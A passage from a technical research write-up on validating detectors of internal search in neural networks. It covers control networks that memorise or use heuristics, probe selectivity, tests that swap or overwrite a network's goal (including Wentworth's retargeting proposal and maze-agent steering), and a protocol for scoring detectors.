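| Network that follows one heuristic | The detector takes high accuracy on new graphs for search | It follows the heuristic where heuristic and search disagree |

### Untrained networks

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues call their extraction procedure "highly specific" because it found path merging in the trained networks but not in one with random starting weights. The comparison shows that the procedure doesn't produce merges from the edge list alone.

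This test is easy to pass, though. In a network with random weights, each position probably spreads its attention thinly over all 128 tokens, so removing one attention entry would rarely lower a logit by the required 0.4. A procedure that mistook any strong attention for merging would also report no merging in these networks. The trained networks that gave wrong answers were a harder test, and the procedure still reported merging in them on most inputs.

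A researcher could make the untrained control harder by taking a network that searches and shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys the algorithm.

### When the probe learns the answer itself

An untrained network is an especially useful control for detectors that contain a trained part, such as a probe. Its activations can still contain the whole edge list, and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn to find the path from those edges. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

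"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" proposes a **control task** that a probe can learn only by memorising. The paper tested probes that predict the parts of speech of English words from activations in the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

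| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is hardly more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it memorises random labels far better. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not.

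Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may score higher on the first layer simply because that layer makes each word easier to identify.

Barez and colleagues present high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But on a graph task, the original recipe can make a good probe look bad. Saparov's networks have only 41 node names, each with its own coordinate in the input. Even a linear probe could learn a random label for every name perfectly, so its selectivity could not rise above zero. Yet knowing the names wouldn't help the probe find a path, because the generator shuffles them in every graph.

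*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a similar objection for language. The control task gives a word such as "love" the same label, noun or verb, in every sentence, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. One of its probes reached 74.48% on a random-label task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but other tests in the paper gave evidence against this.

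For a path probe, it makes more sense to give each combination of graph and goal a random label and keep that label when the edge order changes. This measures how much the probe can memorise, but not whether it can work out the path. To test that, the researcher has to train the probe again on the untrained network. If it reads the path equally well there, the probe is doing the search. Hewitt and Liang likewise recommend using control tasks alongside baselines with random representations.

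### Networks that memorised a set of graphs

A network that has memorised its training graphs solves them perfectly without searching. The star-graph networks of Xu and colleagues that memorised when they failed to learn the planning step can serve as controls of this kind.

A researcher can deliberately build a control network that does not search by training it for many passes on a fixed set of star graphs with arms of four edges. Xu's small networks never learned to search at that length. Each graph should appear with several goals. Otherwise the network can memorise one answer per graph without using the goal, and a detector based on sensitivity to the goal would pass the test too easily.

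The main check is to test the network on fresh graphs from the same generator. If the graphs have two arms, accuracy should fall from nearly 100% to about 50%. The researcher should also rename the nodes of the training graphs without changing their structure. This would not affect a network that searches, but the accuracy of one that has memorised the names should fall to chance. Reordering the edges shows whether the network remembers the graph or the exact text of the prompt, neither of which would count as search.

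The detector should then examine the *training* graphs, because the network answers those correctly. Xu and colleagues found that their failed networks spread attention almost evenly, but they measured this on the test set, where the networks were guessing. On a graph they remember, the same networks might attend mainly to the correct arm, and an attention-based detector could raise a false alarm.

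### Routes stored in the weights

All the networks described so far receive the graph in the prompt. A network can instead train on one fixed graph, receive only the start and the goal, and rely on what it learned about the graph in training. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how this works. For the two-arm graph, the prompt would name S as the start and C as the goal, and the network would have to write the path.

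They prove that one layer with one attention head is enough to do this for any fixed graph, provided that the network is wide enough. In a simplified version of the network, the score of each possible next node $k$ is the sum of two stored numbers:

$$\text{logit}(k) = M_{i,k} + V_{t,k}$$

Here $i$ is the current node and $t$ is the goal. Training makes $M_{i,k}$ large if the edge $i \to k$ occurred in the training paths, and $V_{t,k}$ large if $k$ occurred after the start on a training path to $t$. In the two-arm graph, the row of $M$ for S has large entries for A and D, and the row of $V$ for C has large entries for A, B and C. Only A has a large entry in both rows, so the network moves to A without following any edges beyond it.

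Wang and colleagues found this pattern in ordinary one-layer transformers too. Almost all the attention went to the goal, and the weights closely matched the edges when the graph had 100 nodes and the network's vectors had 120 numbers. Accuracy fell as graphs grew towards 500 nodes. Extra attention heads made little difference, and extra layers gave at most a slight improvement.

This control is demanding because the network's answers change with the goal, and a probe could well decode from its activations which nodes lead to C. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the same kind of prompt to evaluate planning, so a researcher could easily mistake such a network for a positive example.

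New graphs can't be used as a check here, because the prompt has no place for a graph. Renaming the nodes only turns the prompt into a question about other nodes. Wang and colleagues instead tested pairs of nodes whose route combines pieces of several training paths. Suppose training included the paths S→A→B, B→C and S→D→E→F, but no path that went through A to C. The network then has no stored link between A and C, so for a route from S to C it has to guess whether A or D comes next. A network that searched its stored edges could join S→A→B to B→C. Accuracy on such pairs was much lower in most cases, even with six layers.

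### A map that makes distant nodes neighbours

However, success on unseen routes doesn't prove that a fixed-graph network searches. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on one huge star graph. The networks learned every edge in both directions, and the first node of the path for 75% of the arms. They then had to name the first node for each remaining arm, given only its last node.

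The networks succeeded on star graphs with arms of up to ten edges and on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with up to 100% accuracy. When the graph is in the prompt, networks with ordinary next-token training fail on much smaller stars.

The way the network stores the nodes explains this. In an *associative* memory, each node has an arbitrary vector and a separate table holds the edges. Getting from C to A takes one lookup for each edge. In a *geometric* memory, training moves the vectors of nodes on the same arm closer together. A, B and C might point in one direction and D, E and F in another. The network can then choose the neighbour of S whose vector is most similar to C's, which takes one comparison however long the arm is.

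Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such clusters even in networks trained only on single edges. They also report that networks fail to learn the path task when their node vectors stay frozen at random values. This supports the explanation, because frozen vectors can't form clusters.

The result seems to conflict with *ALPINE*, where networks didn't infer unseen connections. The theory in *ALPINE* gives each node its own fixed coordinate, so clusters can't form. Its trained networks could have formed clusters, but they were trained on whole forward paths, without separate training on edges in both directions. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

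A network with a geometric memory should still count as a negative control, because it doesn't step through the path when it answers and can't handle any graph other than the one it was trained on. A detector that looks for a representation of the distance to the goal would wrongly report search in this network, because the node vectors encode that distance.

Freezing the vectors before training produces a different control network, which stores edges but guesses on unseen arms. When training stops also matters, because on a tiny star graph, associative storage formed within two training steps, while geometric storage took about 100.

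To confirm that a successful network relies on geometry, the researcher should compare the vectors at the two ends of each arm. The researcher could also swap the last edges of two arms, so that B leads to F and E leads to C, and briefly train the network only on the new edges. A network that follows stored edges should soon choose D for C, while one that compares vectors might keep choosing A until training moves C's vector to the other cluster.

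### A heuristic that solves almost every random graph

Ye and colleagues did the most detailed study of a network that relies on a heuristic. Their two-layer connectivity networks solved almost all new random graphs but almost none made of two chains or two cliques. The random graphs had 20 nodes and an 8% chance of an edge between each pair, which gives about 15 edges. Trying many training settings didn't fix the failure.

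A lack of layers wasn't the cause. To show this, Ye and colleagues study a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to the existing activations instead of adding it. Let $T$ be the table of neighbours, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 1 for each node paired with itself. An entry of $T^m$ is then positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $m$ edges apart. With suitable weights, a layer that already has $T^m$ can compute

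$$(T^m\,T^m)\,T^m = T^{3m}$$

so the reach triples with each layer, which gives an $L$-layer network its capacity of $3^L$ edges. Ye and colleagues compare this with the graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two connected nodes. In two chains of ten nodes, the diameter is 9, which is exactly the capacity of two layers. In two cliques it is 1.

They also prove that no non-negative weights can do better. The proof considers two possibilities:

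- **Some layer links two unconnected nodes in some graph.** The error can be traced back to a small number of nodes, at most 12 in a two-layer network. Now copy those nodes and their edges into a new graph with 23 nodes, and join the other 11 into a chain of ten edges. Since nothing in the network is negative, the chain can't cancel the error. The network therefore fails on a graph with a diameter of 10.
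- **No layer ever makes such an error.** Information about a node can then travel at most three times as far with each layer. Two nodes ten edges apart get a score of zero from a two-layer network, although a path connects them.

### How graphs beyond capacity teach the heuristic

If the network has the right capacity, the explanation must lie in what it learns. Renaming the nodes shouldn't change which of them are connected, and Ye and colleagues observe that training makes the networks respect this symmetry. They prove that, if every layer respects it and the weights are non-negative, each block of a layer's weights has the form $aI + bJ$. $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix filled with ones. Applied to the table of neighbours, such a block gives

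$$T(aI + bJ)\,T = a\,T^2 + b\,dd^{\top}$$

where $d$ lists the degree of each node, meaning its number of links (including the one to itself). The $a$ part counts routes through shared neighbours and can build up longer connections from layer to layer. The $b$ part multiplies the degrees of two nodes and ignores whether anything connects them.

The two-arm graph shows the difference if we remove S and let the edges run both ways. A and C are connected through B, but no path connects A and F.

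| Pair | Connected? | Entry of $T^2$ | Product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Yes | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| A and F | No | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Degree counting works quite well on random graphs because nodes with many links usually belong to the same large cluster, which isn't true in a graph made of two cliques.

Whether training strengthens the degree-counting part depends on two opposing effects. Let $D_{ij}$ be how much a small increase in this part would raise the score of nodes $i$ and $j$, and let $\phi_{ij}$ be the predicted probability that they are connected. The loss then changes in proportion to the average over graphs of

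$$\sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}} D_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected pairs}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}$$

Training shrinks the degree-counting part if the result is positive and strengthens it if the result is negative. A connected pair that the network already rates at 99% adds almost nothing to the second sum, because its weight is about 0.01. A connected pair rated at 10% has a weight of 9.

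Early in training, the network scores most connected pairs too low, so both the $a$ part and the degree-counting part grow. In a one-layer network on graphs with eight nodes, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the $a$ part handles the pairs within capacity, and the second sum mostly vanishes for them. Training on graphs with unconnected clusters then shrinks the degree-counting part.

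Pairs beyond capacity change this balance. The $a$ part can't connect them, so their predicted probabilities stay low and their weights stay large. The network can raise their scores only by counting degrees, so it keeps the heuristic if training includes too many connected graphs whose diameter exceeds $3^L$. The proofs assume non-negative weights, and suppressing the heuristic also requires the first sum to exceed the second. Ye and colleagues didn't require non-negative weights in their experiments, but the predictions still held.

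### A matched pair

This theory suggests a simple way to get two networks that differ mainly in their algorithm, which is to train one on all random graphs and the other only on graphs within its capacity. Ye and colleagues did this with ordinary two-layer transformers. The network trained only on graphs with diameters up to 9 also worked on two chains of ten nodes, while the one trained on all graphs failed. The restriction helped on cliques as well.

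The two networks share an architecture, a task and a random graph generator. If a detector returns "search" for one and "no search" for the other, neither the architecture nor the task can explain the difference. Accuracy can't explain it either if both networks do equally well on the graphs that the detector examines. The researcher should check this on new random graphs with diameters up to 9, because both networks were trained on graphs of those diameters.

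The restricted data must still contain graphs whose diameter equals the network's capacity. One-layer networks, which have a capacity of 3, didn't learn a general solution when no training graph had a diameter above 2. A few graphs beyond capacity did no harm.

Renaming the nodes doesn't distinguish this pair. Ye and colleagues measure how closely a network's output on a renamed graph matches its output on the original graph after the same renaming. This is a good test for memorised names, but degree counting doesn't depend on names, so a network that uses it can pass perfectly. The difference shows only on graphs such as chains and cliques, where degrees are misleading.

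### Plant a heuristic in a path task

The connectivity task has no goal or next step, so this pair can't test detectors that look for either. A researcher could build a similar pair for the first-step task by planting a shortcut. Adding a node X and an edge A→X to the two-arm graph with goal C would leave A with two outgoing edges and D with one. The rule "take the neighbour with more outgoing edges" would then give the right answer without search.

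One network trains on graphs in which the extra edge always marks the correct arm. Its twin trains on graphs in which the edge appears on a random arm, so it doesn't help find the correct one. Both training sets need a mixture of arm lengths, because otherwise the twin may never learn to search. If training succeeds, both networks will be almost perfect on graphs where the edge marks the correct arm.

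The test graphs should then put the extra edge on the wrong arm. For goal C, that means D→X instead of A→X. The network that relies on the cue should choose D every time and score close to 0%, while its twin should still choose A. A score near zero shows which rule the network follows, so it is much better evidence than accuracy at chance, which a network that searches might also produce if an unfamiliar input disrupted it.

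Some heuristics never give a definite wrong answer. For example, the tree network's rule against leaves exempts the goal, so it can produce a tie but can't rank a leaf above the correct arm. If a control uses such a rule, the researcher has to show that accuracy drops to chance on ties and stays high on graphs of the same size where the rule determines the choice.

### Networks that do both

Ye and colleagues describe their unrestricted networks as learning a mixture of the algorithm and the heuristic, so these networks aren't pure negative controls. On an ordinary random graph, such a network might connect one pair of nodes by following links and another by counting degrees. A detector that returns "search" could therefore be right about much of the computation, even though the network fails on every pair of chains.

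A researcher could build a purer control from the simplified transformer by forcing $a$ to be zero in every block throughout training. This leaves only the degree-counting part and the direct links in the input, so the network can't join links into a path. Ye and colleagues don't report this experiment, so the network's accuracy on random graphs is unknown. If it is low, the network would be a poor match.

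Networks that mix the algorithm with the heuristic can also be useful in themselves. Ye and colleagues produced networks that rely on the heuristic to different degrees by varying the share of training graphs beyond capacity. They measured how much of the total squared weight belongs to the algorithmic part and how much to the heuristic part. The simplified networks still solved the two-chain graphs perfectly when the algorithmic part had more than roughly 90% of the total. A detector that returns a score instead of a yes-or-no answer should rank such networks by how much they rely on the heuristic.

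We can't infer from the share of the weights how many answers depend on each part, though. A network with 8% of its weight in the degree-counting heuristic might give the same answers without it, or might depend on it for a few difficult pairs. To label a single input, the researcher can remove the heuristic and the algorithmic part separately and check whether the answer changes. If it changes only when the algorithmic part is removed, that supports the label "search". If either part alone is enough to produce the answer, the input is best left out.

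### Could a control be searching after all?

A builder may label a network a negative control only because nobody has noticed that it searches. If a detector then flags the network, the test would count a correct detection as a false alarm. The network that stores a star graph in its weights shows why this worry is reasonable. Under the usual view of memory as a table of separate facts, it should have failed on unseen arms. It succeeded, and researchers needed further analysis to find an explanation that doesn't involve search.

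Failure on a well-chosen graph only partly answers this objection, because it shows only that search didn't determine the network's output on that graph. The network might still search on easier graphs, as Saparov's network trained on naive graphs probably does at short lookaheads. It might also search on the hard graph, with a heuristic then overriding the result. The label should therefore cover only inputs like those the researcher tested.

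Limits on what a network can compute are more convincing evidence that it does not search. A one-layer network whose single head attends only to the goal cannot follow a chain of stored edges in one forward pass. A degree-counting network with $a$ fixed at zero has a similar guarantee. Untrained networks are nearly as safe, because random weights are extremely unlikely to implement a search. The "no search" label is least certain for large networks that memorised their training graphs, because they have enough layers to search and their failures are the only evidence that they don't.

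When a detector flags one of these control networks, the researcher should identify the specific search it reports and test for that search directly. If the detector identifies certain activations as the path from C back to A, replacing them with those for the path from F to D should change the first step in the network's answer. If the answer stays the same, the flag is a false alarm as far as the answer is concerned. If the answer changes, the control may need to be relabeled as a network that searches, though stored routes could produce the same effect.

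Researchers have to fix the rules for changing a control network's label before anyone runs the detector. Otherwise, the detector's supporters could explain away every false alarm as a hidden search. Using several kinds of control, each trained from several random starts, also helps. One flagged network might contain a search that its builder missed, but it is unlikely that a memorising network, a fixed-graph network and a degree counter all do.

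## Test whether the goal can be swapped when the goal is part of the prompt

If a network searches, it should be possible to give its search another goal. A researcher can test this by finding where the network stores its goal, writing in a different one, and checking whether the network plans for it. In the graph tasks, the simplest swap shows very little about whether the network searches, because the goal is a token in the prompt and training has already taught the network to respond to it.

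### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth (2022) proposed overwriting an AI's goal this way in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Wentworth assumes that the AI has an internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, and an internal search process that can take many goals. Researchers would find both and make the concept the search's goal. This would correct an AI that had learned the wrong goal, but somebody would still have to choose the right one. Wentworth doesn't think the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

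In the two-arm graph, the first assumption is easy to satisfy because every possible goal has its own token. Only the second assumption is in doubt, so graph tasks seem like a good place to test it.

Some commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that a real search would retarget so cleanly. One pointed out that the search algorithm A* would need a new heuristic as well as a new goal. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that speeds up its search with specialised ways of judging who is likely to win. These would no longer help if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, can guide a search between any two points in a maze.

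The tree network seems to have both kinds of mechanism. Its deduction heads follow edges from any node they are given, while its rule about leaves suits a task in which every goal is a leaf. Such a network might search well and still do worse when its goal is changed.

Wentworth also recommends retargeting only the outermost search, because a search may call itself on smaller problems. In the tree network, this means overwriting the goal at the last position and leaving the registers unchanged, since they climb the tree from other nodes.

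Sometimes a retargeting test isn't available. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decodes plans from inside a network that plays Sokoban and finds signs that it searches, including variations on a plan that it seems to consider. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes how such a network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and prunes them at obstacles. But *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025), a write-up of preliminary research, calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban, so a detector that required successful retargeting would miss this search.

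### Why swapping the goal token proves so little

The problem with the simplest test follows from how the tasks work:

1. The goal is part of the input. The prompt for the two-arm graph includes "goal C".
2. A network that solves the task answers A when the goal is C and D when the goal is F. Changing C to F in the prompt must therefore change its answer from A to D.
3. This is true however the network gets its answers. The lookup table with 5,040 rows has one row for this graph with goal C and another for the same graph with goal F, so its answer changes too.
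4. A successful swap therefore shows that the network is competent at the task, but not that it searches.

The success rate of the swap follows almost entirely from accuracy. If a network answers 99% of questions correctly for the original goals and 99% for the replacements, both answers are correct in at least 98% of pairs. For a searching network and a lookup table that are equally accurate,

$$\frac{P(\text{swap works} \mid \text{search})}{P(\text{swap works} \mid \text{lookup table})} \approx 1$$

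so a successful swap gives no reason to favour one over the other.

A real network's memory is incomplete, so it may have stored the answer for goal C but not for goal F. It would then fail when the goal is swapped from C to F, which would show that it relies on memory. A test on unseen questions would show the same thing, because the network fails when the question with goal F is new, whether or not the researcher made it by editing a question about C.

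The swap is still worth running as a first check because it catches networks that ignore the goal. The two goals must require different first steps. For example, changing the goal from C to B would leave the correct answer at A.

### Overwrite the goal inside the network

After the tree network's first layer, its last position holds a copy of the goal. A researcher could keep goal C in the prompt and replace this copy with one from a run with goal F. If the answer changes to D, the later layers rely on the copy rather than the goal token in the prompt.

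Replacing activations to swap the goal can be equivalent to changing the prompt. The goal can affect only the three positions that follow the edge list, so if the researcher replaces the activations at all three, the rest of the run is identical to an ordinary run with goal F. Any network that can answer the question with goal F will pass. Replacing the activations at only the last position is more informative, but it mainly shows where the goal information is. A network that copied the goal to that position and then looked up a stored answer would also pass.

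The test is more useful if the replacement activation comes from a different graph, because the result can then distinguish a transplanted goal from a transplanted answer. If F lies on the arm that begins with A in the other graph, the network should output D, the correct step towards F in the original graph, when the patched activation contains the goal, and A when it already contains the answer. In the tree network, the patch has to be made right after the first layer. One layer later, the last position also holds the node before F in the other graph, and the climb would continue from there.

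A researcher can also overwrite an intermediate result. After the second layer, the last position has fetched B, the node before C. If the researcher replaces B with E, the next deduction head should fetch D, even though the goal is still C. Unlike in Brinkmann and colleagues' causal scrubbing, the researcher deliberately inserts the wrong node and predicts the new answer.

A table that maps the graph and the goal directly to the answer has no B to replace, so this test rules it out. But a network could also pass by storing the routes of one fixed graph as chains and recalling them backwards, one node per layer. Replacing B with E would move the network onto the other stored route. To rule out this kind of recall, the researcher has to repeat the test on new graphs.

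### Use goals that training left out

**Inner nodes.** The tree network's goals were always leaves, so a researcher could test it with an inner node, such as B or E, as the goal. The correct first steps are A and D, respectively. Any node name can belong to a leaf in some training tree, so B has appeared as a goal before, but never in the middle of an arm.

A table with entries only for leaves would fail this test. A network that searches could also fail, for reasons unrelated to the search. If it uses one token per name, unlike the tree network, a head that attends to the edge ending in B might also attend to B→C. This can't happen with leaves because each leaf appears in only one edge.

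A network with stored routes could pass this test by finding the route that contains B, even if that route was stored for goal C. The networks that store a fixed graph geometrically could pass even more easily, because B's vector already points in a similar direction to A's.

Training networks with inner nodes as goals helps them learn to search, but then these goals are no longer new to them. The researcher would have to hold out something else from training, perhaps nodes with two predecessors.

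The prompt can also name more than one acceptable goal. If the graph has a third arm, S → K → L → M, and the prompt names both C and F as acceptable goals, the first step can be A or D, but not K. A binary tree with 16 nodes can have eight leaves, which makes 255 possible sets of goals instead of eight single ones. A table with a separate entry for every set quickly becomes too large.

A network with stored routes doesn't need such a table, because it can pick one of the named goals and retrieve the route to it. Finding the nearer of two goals is harder, but the network could store the length of each route and compare the lengths.

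The prompt could instead mark F as red and ask for a path to a red node. The network then has to work out which node is red before it can find a path, which rules out a lookup table indexed only by the goal's name. But a network could still identify F first and then retrieve a stored route to it.

Both tests show how flexibly a network accepts a goal, which is close to what Wentworth means by general-purpose search. They provide much less evidence about how the network finds the path. They also require some training in the new format, or the network may fail because the format is unfamiliar. One could train it on pairs of goals and test it on sets of three, or train it on two properties separately and test it on their combination.

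### Remove the goal from the input

Suppose every training graph contains a node named C, at a random position, and the correct path always leads there. The prompt gives the edges and the start but no goal. A network that solves new graphs of this kind must have learned from training that C is the goal. If a researcher finds the relevant part of the network and changes it so that the network heads for F, the second step of the argument above no longer applies, because every correct path in training led to C.

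A network that has stored only routes to C would fail, but one that has stored a single fixed graph geometrically could pass. If the edit replaces C's vector with F's, the network compares the neighbours of S with F and chooses D. An edit made by further training could also add routes that the original network didn't have.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* shows how hard such results are to interpret. It studies a transformer with about five million parameters, trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The game rewards many achievements, some of which require others first, and has no single final goal.

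The first attempt at retargeting used linear probes to predict what the agent would achieve, gather or craft next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and possessions often make the next step obvious. Adding the probe directions to the agent's activations didn't make it pursue other goals.

In the second attempt, the researcher changed the agent's weights. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, and then transferred the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights were enough to make the original agent do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. For the most part, the researcher could transfer weights for two goals together, and the agent then pursued both.

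This is impressive control, but the write-up describes partly retargetable "reflexes", not long-range reasoning that can take a new goal. Each set of weights seems specific to one goal, and strengthening the set for coal may just strengthen habits useful for getting coal. The transferred weights also come from 50 million extra steps of training on the new reward, so they may contain new behaviour as well as a new goal. A retargeting test that allows this kind of training can't show that an existing search has been given a new target.

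### A maze network with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, steered a network by changing its activations, without further training. Another team had trained the network by reinforcement learning to guide a mouse to cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. At every step, it sees a picture of the whole maze and chooses a move.

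In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. The network therefore has two goals. Only the cheese is marked in its input, and the attraction to the corner comes from training.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network track the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations, with high values where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes and recorded what happened at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They also removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to each square of the maze by raising activations at the corresponding point in the grid.

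| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in another place | The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes |
| Use the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place | It changed in 11% |
| Raise one activation in one channel | Average path score 0.647 |
| Raise one activation in each of the 11 channels | Average path score 0.695 |

The other 60% were not necessarily failures, because the new cheese position may call for the same move as the old one. But the 11% shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, as Mini and colleagues acknowledge.

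It would be easy to read the path scores as success rates, but they are something else. For a target $t$ steps away, the score is

$$\sqrt[t]{\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of making the correct move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. It is an average probability per step. If every step had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without any detour only about 2.6% of the time. It might still arrive after some wandering, which the score ignores.

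Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well for targets further from the path to the top-right corner, but on average they made targets at every distance easier to reach.

Most of this result amounts to overwriting the network's internal copy of the cheese's location. The network was trained to follow cheese in its input, and the edits make it behave as if the cheese were somewhere else. The edits go beyond the trained task only in that many of the targets lie outside the area where the cheese appeared in training.

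The corner is the better comparison for a goal that doesn't appear in the input. Mini and colleagues took a maze, opened a path to a higher point at the top right, and subtracted the original activations from the new ones. Adding the difference to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. So they could strengthen the goal that came from training, but they didn't weaken it this way or move it elsewhere.

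None of these results shows that the network searches. It is unlikely to have stored whole routes for unfamiliar mazes, but it could combine stored navigation habits with a tendency to approach whatever location the channels mark. Mini and colleagues found that the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. A search for the shortest path should not depend on straight-line distance.

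Similar experiments on maze-solving transformers would need to change the target inside the network, because the prompt already names it. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, lists retargeting to different goals among its open questions.

### Use known goals to check methods for finding unknown ones

Having the goal in the prompt helps when testing whether a method can find a network's goal, though it is a weakness when testing whether the network searches. The researcher knows which token names the goal and can follow it through the network. In the tree network, probes have already shown where the copy of the goal appears. Few other networks provide such a clear answer to check a method's results against.

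*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) describes an attempt to find the part of a small agent that sets the goal of its search. If a method finds nothing in such an agent, it may have missed the goal, or the agent may have no explicit goal. The failed probes on the Craftax agent are ambiguous in the same way. If the same method had first found the goal copy in the tree network, its failure on one of these agents would be better evidence that the agent had no goal representation of that kind.

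For a fair check, the method should get only the information it would have on a network with no goal in its input. Comparing two prompts with different goals makes the copy of the goal easy to find, but this can't be done when there is no goal token to change. The researcher should also vary the goal's position in the prompt during training, so that a method can't succeed by always pointing to the same place.

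The remaining gap is between a goal the network copies from its prompt and one it learned in training. A researcher could narrow this gap by training one network on both kinds of goal. Most prompts would name a goal. The rest would leave the goal position blank, and their correct path would lead to C. The researcher could use the prompts that name a goal to find where the network represents it, then check whether C appears in the same place when the position is blank, and whether replacing C with F there sends the network down the other arm.

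## Score a detector on networks whose algorithm is known

A researcher with a collection of searching networks and controls can run a detector on all of them and count its mistakes. There seems to be no published trial of a search detector on trained networks of both kinds. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* comes closest, because Saparov and colleagues ran their path-merging procedure on several trained networks and an untrained control. But a simple accuracy test would have picked out the untrained network just as well.

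*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides a better template for a trial, although its task doesn't involve graphs. It uses transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each program. All 600 networks are more than 96% accurate, so you can't tell from its accuracy which program a network runs.

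One method estimates whether two networks run the same algorithm. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its answers. It then checks whether one variant's activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the other network. If both networks run the same algorithm, either outcome should be equally likely, and the score is close to 1. The score averaged 0.43 among sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

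A researcher could turn this into a search detector by comparing an unknown network's activations with those of a network known to search. The detector would probably miss some searches, because networks can search in different ways. For example, one network may work backward from the goal step by step while another merges sets of reachable nodes, and their activations may have little in common.

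### Running the trial

1. State what the detector has to find, for instance search within one forward pass, at the first step, on graphs with lookaheads from 3 to 8. Decide whether it may decline to answer. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, allow their planning detector a "can't say" verdict, which a trial should count separately.
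2. Collect networks that differ in task, architecture, random seed and training data, with both labels in as many of these groups as possible. If every searching network had six layers and every control had two, a detector could get a perfect score by counting layers.
3. Divide the networks into a tuning set and a test set. Keep all the seeds of one recipe (the same task, architecture and training data) in the same set. Adjust the detector and its threshold on the tuning set only.
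4. Freeze the detector. Someone else keeps the labels, gives the test files neutral names, and reveals the labels only after receiving every verdict.
5. Score a second "detector" that looks only at accuracy and returns "search" whenever a network gets at least 95% of the examined inputs right.
6. Report the verdicts for each input and each network, and list the false alarms by kind of control. Fix in advance how the verdicts on inputs combine, for instance "search" if the detector flags more than half of 200 inputs.

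The fifth step is to check that the label can't be predicted from accuracy on the task. For the same reason, it's best to report untrained networks separately and to use only controls that solve the examined inputs as well as the searching networks do.

If a network searches on only some graphs, a detector that flags 60% of its inputs may be exactly right, but a single verdict for the whole network would not show this.

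### Three kinds of detector

Most ideas for detecting search in these networks rely on one of three kinds of evidence. A detector can use a probe to read later steps of the path before the network outputs the first one. It can replace an intermediate step and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Or it can ignore the activations and test the network on graphs deeper than those in its training data. The table gives the verdicts expected from each, based on how the networks work. Nobody seems to have measured them side by side.

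| Network | Probe for later steps | Replace an intermediate step | Test on deeper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Search | Search, if the researcher finds where the network stores the step | Search up to the network's depth limit, no search beyond it |
| Untrained | No search, if the probe can't find the path by itself | No search | No search |
| Memorised its training graphs | Search if it recalls whole routes, otherwise no search | No search, unless it recalls routes node by node | No search |
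| Trained on one fixed graph | Search (false alarm) | No search, unless it recalls routes node by node | No verdict, because the prompt has no place for a new graph |
| Follows one heuristic | Usually no search | Usually no search | Search wherever the shortcut still works (false alarm) |

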